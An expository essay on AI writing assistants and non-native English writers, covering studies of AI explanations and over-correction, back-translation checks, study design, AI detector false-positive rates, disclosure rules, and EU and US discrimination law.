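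In the best randomised test of explanations, *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) taught eight recent English slang expressions to 234 people whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese. Each person got a dictionary page, an AI definition, a simpler AI rewrite of a post containing the expression, an AI explanation of how people use it, or no help. They then wrote messages to an imaginary American friend, and native speakers rated the messages.

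The explanation was the only kind of help that beat no help on every rating. The rewrite made people more confident without reliably improving their messages, which is a concern for tools that only rewrite. No kind of help made participants significantly better at judging whether someone else had used an expression appropriately. Participants also had little ability to recognise a bad answer. To "reheat nachos" means to produce a lesser version of an earlier work, but the AI defined it only as warming up food, and one participant wrote about a dried-out pizza as a result. Another said that with unfamiliar words, the help "adds confusion and I cannot judge whether it is correct".

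The evidence for explaining corrections is weaker. In Mousazadeh's small trial, learners who received explanations fixed more errors while revising, but their essays were not clearly better. Explanations probably do more to help writers choose between suggestions than to teach them English.

### Correcting without rewriting

The Korean student's dormitory sentence needed no change. Researchers call unnecessary changes over-correction, and language models are prone to it because they can always replace a correct but unusual sentence with a more probable one.

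Developers of grammar correction distinguish minimal edits, which fix only clear errors, from fluency edits, which also make the text smoother. Standard minimal-edit benchmarks use learners' writing and penalise a wrong change more than a missed error, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains. The usual score combines precision $P$, the share of the tool's changes that were needed, with recall $R$, the share of needed changes that it made:

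$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Under the F0.5 measure, which gives precision more weight than recall, a cautious tool with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while an eager one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.44. This weighting suits a writer who can't spot a wrong correction. But the cautious tool leaves 60% of the errors in place, and the Flemish recruiters reacted to as few as two errors.

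*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reviews evidence that the wording of a prompt can move a model between the minimal and fluency styles. It also reduces over-correction by adding a list of error types to the prompt and giving the model sentences in larger batches. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct the same sentence several times and keeps only the changes that appear in enough of the versions. For example, if all five corrections of "We finish the experiment in three week and it give good result" change "week" to "weeks" but only two change "good" to "strong", a majority rule keeps "weeks" and rejects "strong". The method improved $F_{0.5}$ and made results depend less on the prompt, but it was not designed to catch errors that the model misses.

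These benchmark results don't show that writers do better with a cautious tool. Caution is still a sensible default, because writers can ask for more help if they want it but may not know when they are getting too much.

### Alternatives, tone and the choice of English

When a tool returns one rewritten sentence, the writer can only accept or refuse it. Langsmith, an editor for research papers, instead lets writers mark the words they want changed and choose from several revisions. Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) tested it with 16 Japanese students, who each revised two machine-translated abstracts, one with Langsmith and one with only an error checker. An automatic metric scored how close the results were to expert translators' versions.

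| Version of the abstract | Score |
|---|---|
| Machine-translated draft | −0.70 |
| Revised by Langsmith alone | −0.51 |
| Revised by a student alone | −0.51 |
| Revised by a student with Langsmith | −0.45 |

Students working with the tool did significantly better than the students or the tool alone, and 14 of the 16 students found multiple suggestions helpful. The study was small and tested a tool that its own makers were selling, and no human judged the results.

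The order of the suggestions matters too. Langsmith put the revisions with the lowest perplexity at the top, so the easiest choice was also the most predictable. This order gives writers some say over each sentence but still moves them all towards the same style. Listing the suggestions that change the least first would avoid this. Each suggestion should also have a note on tone ("more formal", "more certain than your version"), because the Korean students used the explanations to judge tone. Several of them wanted the same information about their own sentence so they could tell whether it needed replacing.

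Letting writers choose a variety of English is a less developed idea. Gruber (2026), in *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master “Standard Academic English”*, argues against the claim in that title. Gruber wants tools that comment on clarity and intelligibility as well as grammar and punctuation, and models trained partly on academic English written by people who share no first language. Gruber also suggests that students could sort a checker's corrections in class into those that affect clarity or accuracy and those that only enforce a convention. Software could sort them the same way, and a writer who had chosen Nigerian English could turn off the corrections that only enforce a convention.

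There seems to be no user study of such a setting. Navneet and colleagues found that some models strip out far fewer markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English than others, so developers can probably reduce the loss. Nigerian readers would still have to judge whether a model can write good Nigerian English on request, rather than a caricature of it.

### Checking the meaning in the writer's first language

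A Brazilian nurse might not notice in English that an assistant had cut "some" from "the drug may help some patients", but she would see it at once in Portuguese. She could draft in Portuguese, have the assistant write the English, and compare her draft with the software's translation of that English back into Portuguese.

The Korean students used back-translation more than any other aid, in 56% of paraphrasing events on average, but it did not determine which suggestion they accepted. Some also used it to judge style, assuming that an awkward English sentence would sound awkward in Korean. This is unreliable because translation software tends to smooth out awkward phrasing. *Use of an AI-Powered Rewriting Support Software in Context with Other Tools*, a later study of Langsmith, reports that most participants combined Langsmith with other tools such as machine translation, and that those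 who used translation judged Langsmith's suggestions differently from those who did not.

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found that back-translation made people more confident in their texts without making the texts better. In the study, 52 English speakers, nearly all of them native, used a machine translator to write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian. Their confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5 when they saw a back-translation and 2.84 when the software highlighted possible errors instead. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the overall quality of the texts almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13 respectively.

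Back-translation can fail completely, because the second translation may correct the errors in the first. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of instruction manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly. It also describes a more favourable study, in which back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

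*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared back-translation with other aids. In the study, 73 English speakers with little Spanish each judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour, first unaided and then with one type of feedback. Highlighted errors did not significantly help, but written explanations, back-translations and question tables did, and the tables helped most. A table lists questions about the original, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. In the nurse's case, the question "Whom does the drug help?" would have the answers "some patients" and "patients".

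Participants who got highlights or explanations changed their minds more often, including from right to wrong. This is a reason to let writers compare two answers in their own language instead of only giving them a verdict. However, the errors were artificial, and the participants knew almost no Spanish, while most non-native writers can read the English they are checking. Those writers may therefore catch more errors than the participants did, or they may trust a familiar-looking sentence too much.

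### Testing whether an assistant narrows the gap

Most of these studies measured how good the text was or how people felt about the tool. Testing whether an assistant reduces a disadvantage would require a different study that includes native writers.

Researchers would first ask participants which languages they grew up with, when they learned English and how well they write it, because names and countries are poor guides to language background. Each participant would write a text without help, such as an application or an abstract, and state its main points in their first language. The researchers would then prepare a corrected version and a rewritten version of each text for a paired comparison. Evaluators who judge such texts professionally would each see only one version of any text, assigned at random.

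Reporting only one measure of the gap can mislead. In this invented example, an assistant raises acceptance rates for both groups.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Native writers accepted | 40% | 52% |
| Non-native writers accepted | 20% | 30% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 22 |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.33 | 1.46 |

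The gap narrows when measured as a ratio of acceptance rates but widens when measured in percentage points or as a ratio of rejection rates. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first measure while a critic cited the other two. Publishing all four acceptance rates, with their uncertainty, lets readers calculate all three measures. In a real hiring experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the ratio hardly changed while the estimated gap in percentage points grew.

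A study that shows an assistant works will usually be too small to show whether it helps native or non-native writers more. The change in the gap between the two groups is the difference between their gains. With groups of equal size, its standard error is twice that of the average gain. If non-native writers' extra gain is as large as the average gain, detecting it takes four times as many texts as detecting the average gain. If the extra gain is half that size, it takes sixteen times as many.

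Evaluations should measure meaning and style separately, because a single similarity score mixes them. To measure meaning, bilingual judges could compare each English version with the writer's own statement of her points and list every claim the assistant added, dropped or strengthened. Each text needs several judges, because their judgments can differ. In the Spanish experiment, five bilingual annotators agreed only moderately on which translations were safe to share (a kappa of 0.449, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Ki and colleagues then used the 20 clearest of the 40 cases, which probably made the task easier than it would be in real life.

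To measure changes in style, researchers can count features such as "we", "perhaps" and markers of a regional variety, or test whether a classifier can still recognise the writer's first language, as Utami and Sasano did. The results will depend on the instruction given to the assistant. Jaques and colleagues used five prompts, from fixing the grammar to expanding on the essay's ideas. Running every prompt on the same drafts would show how much style a writer loses for each further correction. The comparison should also include a professional editor's version, since human editing changes style too.

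Participants should write again some weeks later, on a new topic and without the assistant, and be compared with a group that never had it. Otherwise a study could mistake improvements in the assisted text for improvements in the writer's English. The delay matters because the grammar gains in the meta-analysis of automated feedback had disappeared by the later test.

The choice of benchmark can determine the result. Suppose the reference answer for the lab report is "We completed the experiment within three weeks, obtaining strong results." A corrected sentence, "We finished the experiment in three weeks and it gave good results", has no errors but will score lower than a rewrite that uses the reference's phrases. A developer who trains a tool for that score will produce one that rewrites sentences instead of just correcting them. If a researcher then reports that the tool "improved" non-native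 writing, she has shown only that the writing moved closer to the native-like standard whose fairness is in dispute. Langsmith's metric had this problem, and so did the fluency classifier that Kim and colleagues used. Metrics that need no reference answer may have it too, because nobody yet knows how they respond to over-correction.

Native speakers are the right judges of some writing, such as a joke for an American friend. But a paper on soil chemistry has readers in Brazil, Korea and Germany, so they should be among its judges. The main question for them is whether they understood it correctly the first time.

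### What a detector's error rate should include

Universities and publishers that buy AI detectors should require vendors to report false-positive rates for the kinds of writers and texts that will be checked. An overall rate can be low even when the rate for short essays by English learners is high. Vendors should break the rate down by language background and text length at each threshold the customer can choose, and give the number of human-written texts used to calculate each rate.

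That number matters most when the detector made no mistakes. Suppose it flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 experiment. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of no flags in $n$ independent texts is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

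because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 91 essays it gives 3.3%. At a university that runs 75,000 papers a year, as Vanderbilt did, a rate of 3.3% would mean up to about 2,500 false flags. Supporting a claim of 1% takes 300 texts without a single flag, and about 475 if there is one.

A detector has to be tested on enough human texts from each group to show that its false positive rate is low for that group. Plagramme flagged none of the 29 essays by proficient learners of Czech, but its true rate for them could have been about 10%. A vendor claiming a 1% rate for every combination of two language groups and three length bands needs at least 1,800 human texts, 300 for each combination. Comparing the groups takes more texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300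 from each group. Several essays by the same student provide less evidence than the same number by different students, since detectors tend to repeat their mistakes on one person's style.

The test should also include texts that non-native writers have corrected with an assistant in ways the institution allows, since detectors often flag these.

### Criteria and disclosure rules

Claudia Taubenheim, a research integrity consultant whose first language is German, wants editors to tell reviewers to judge the science before the style, and wants journals to review the language separately. A review form could have one box for the science and another for the English, with only the first counting towards acceptance.

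Scoring language and scientific quality separately may not be enough. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues analysed ratings of scientific quality alone, and abstracts in non-standard English still seemed to get lower ones. It would be safer for a journal to offer every author the same correction tool on its submission site, so that authors can correct errors before referees see them. Taubenheim suggests something similar, along with subsidised editing. For essays, a teacher could mark the argument from a corrected copy and the language from the original.

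Rules on disclosing AI help differ considerably on language editing. Taubenheim reports that most publishers allow AI for light editing of grammar, conciseness and clarity if the author discloses it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe AI writing help in the acknowledgements. Springer Nature's 2025 policy exempted "AI assisted copy editing" of human-written text from disclosure, but not the generation of new content.

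Conferences also disagree about whether authors must disclose help with language. *Text revision in Scientific Writing Assistance* (2023) reports that the ACL asked authors to acknowledge writing tools for its 2023 meeting, unless the tools helped only with the paper's language. NeurIPS had a similar exemption for writing, editing and formatting in 2025. But for its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. A machine learning researcher who has a chatbot correct the articles and plurals in her paper could therefore have to disclose it at one conference but not at another.

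Universities often let each teacher set the rules on AI help. Stanford's 2023 default, for courses whose instructors have no rule of their own, treats AI help like help from another person and asks students to acknowledge anything beyond "incidental use". That is reasonable, but a student with weak English may need corrections in every sentence, and she has to guess whether that is still incidental. A rule that named the kinds of help would be easier to follow. It could require a statement for drafting, possibly for translation and rewriting, but not for correction.

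### The EU AI Act and discrimination law

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on software whose use it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III includes systems that decide on admission to education, evaluate what students have learned, detect prohibited behaviour during tests, filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Software that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt. A grammar checker that an applicant uses on her own letter is not on the list, but the employer's program that scores the letter usually will be. An AI detector probably counts as high-risk when a school uses it on an exam. Its use on take-home coursework is less clear, unless the result affects the mark.

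The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias. Where appropriate, they will also have to give customers the system's performance for the particular groups it will be used on, which is close to the false-positive rates by group that universities need. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

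The Act already requires companies to put machine-detectable marks on AI-generated text, which could affect writers directly. Since 2 December 2026 this has also covered certain systems that were on the market before August. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's text or its meaning. If marking works, it would distinguish generated letters from corrected ones, which detectors do badly. Translation is a harder case because the software supplies every English word but the meaning is the writer's.

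Discrimination law generally protects language only through its link to national origin or ethnicity. US federal regulations define national-origin discrimination to include denying someone a job because they have the linguistic characteristics of a national group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may also have to show that the job requires a neutral-looking practice if it screens out one group more than another. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give cases against such practices low priority, but applicants can still sue.

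The usual test for unequal effects can miss a biased detector. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. In Thuy's hypothetical case, the employer's detector wrongly flags 12% of exercises by applicants like her and 2% of those by native applicants. If the employer rejected everyone flagged, 88% and 98% of the honest applicants would get through, a ratio of 0.90. The detector would pass the test despite wrongly rejecting non-native applicants six times as often. The guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant, but a claimant would need the employer's data to prove that. Thuy applied in Manchester, where the Equality Act 2010 has no such threshold. If a practice disadvantages people of her nationality, the employer must show that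 it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

Students have less protection in the US. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers universities that take federal money, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals cannot sue under it over unintended discrimination. The case was about Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English.

European law accepts some language requirements that go beyond what a job requires day to day. In 1989 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Anita Groener, a Dutch art teacher in Dublin who was refused a permanent post because she failed an Irish test, although she would have taught mainly in English. The court allowed the requirement because it was part of a proportionate policy to promote the national language. Few employers who ask for polished English could make that argument.

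### Where fair rules conflict

Disclosure tells readers how a text was written, but it can also make them trust the writer less and reveal that English is not the writer's first language. Exempting language correction from disclosure removes most of the problem. A journal that does want a statement could collect one from every author on the submission form and show it to referees only after they have scored the paper. Editors could still investigate a suspicious manuscript. Taubenheim also advises non-native authors to keep their first drafts and a record of their AI use. This protects well against false accusations, but it adds paperwork for the people who already spend the most time on a paper. An institution that expects such records should expect them from native writers too.

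Being able to choose a variety of English helps writers less if readers reward only one. Reviewers may mark down a Nigerian doctoral student who keeps her own formal style, and an assistant should tell her so. It should not silently convert her prose to American English, because that takes the decision away from her. It can label some changes "this is an error in any variety" and others "American editors may expect this instead". She will often choose the American form, and she is entitled to. Only editors can make it much less risky for her to keep her own style, for example by stating in their instructions to authors that they accept any consistent variety of English.

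In hiring, writing help makes an application weaker evidence of the applicant's ability, so any fair rule will leave someone worse off. Employers learn little from letters that anyone can generate, but banning assistants brings back the old language penalty. For jobs that don't depend on polished English, a reasonable compromise is a supervised exercise in which everyone has enough time and the same minimal-edit corrector. The corrector removes errors but leaves the applicant's reasoning and knowledge of the job visible. The exercise costs the employer more than reading letters does, so a small firm might use it only for a shortlist, and would then need another way to draw up that shortlist. An employer hiring a copywriter or a translator into English has good reason to switch the corrector off.
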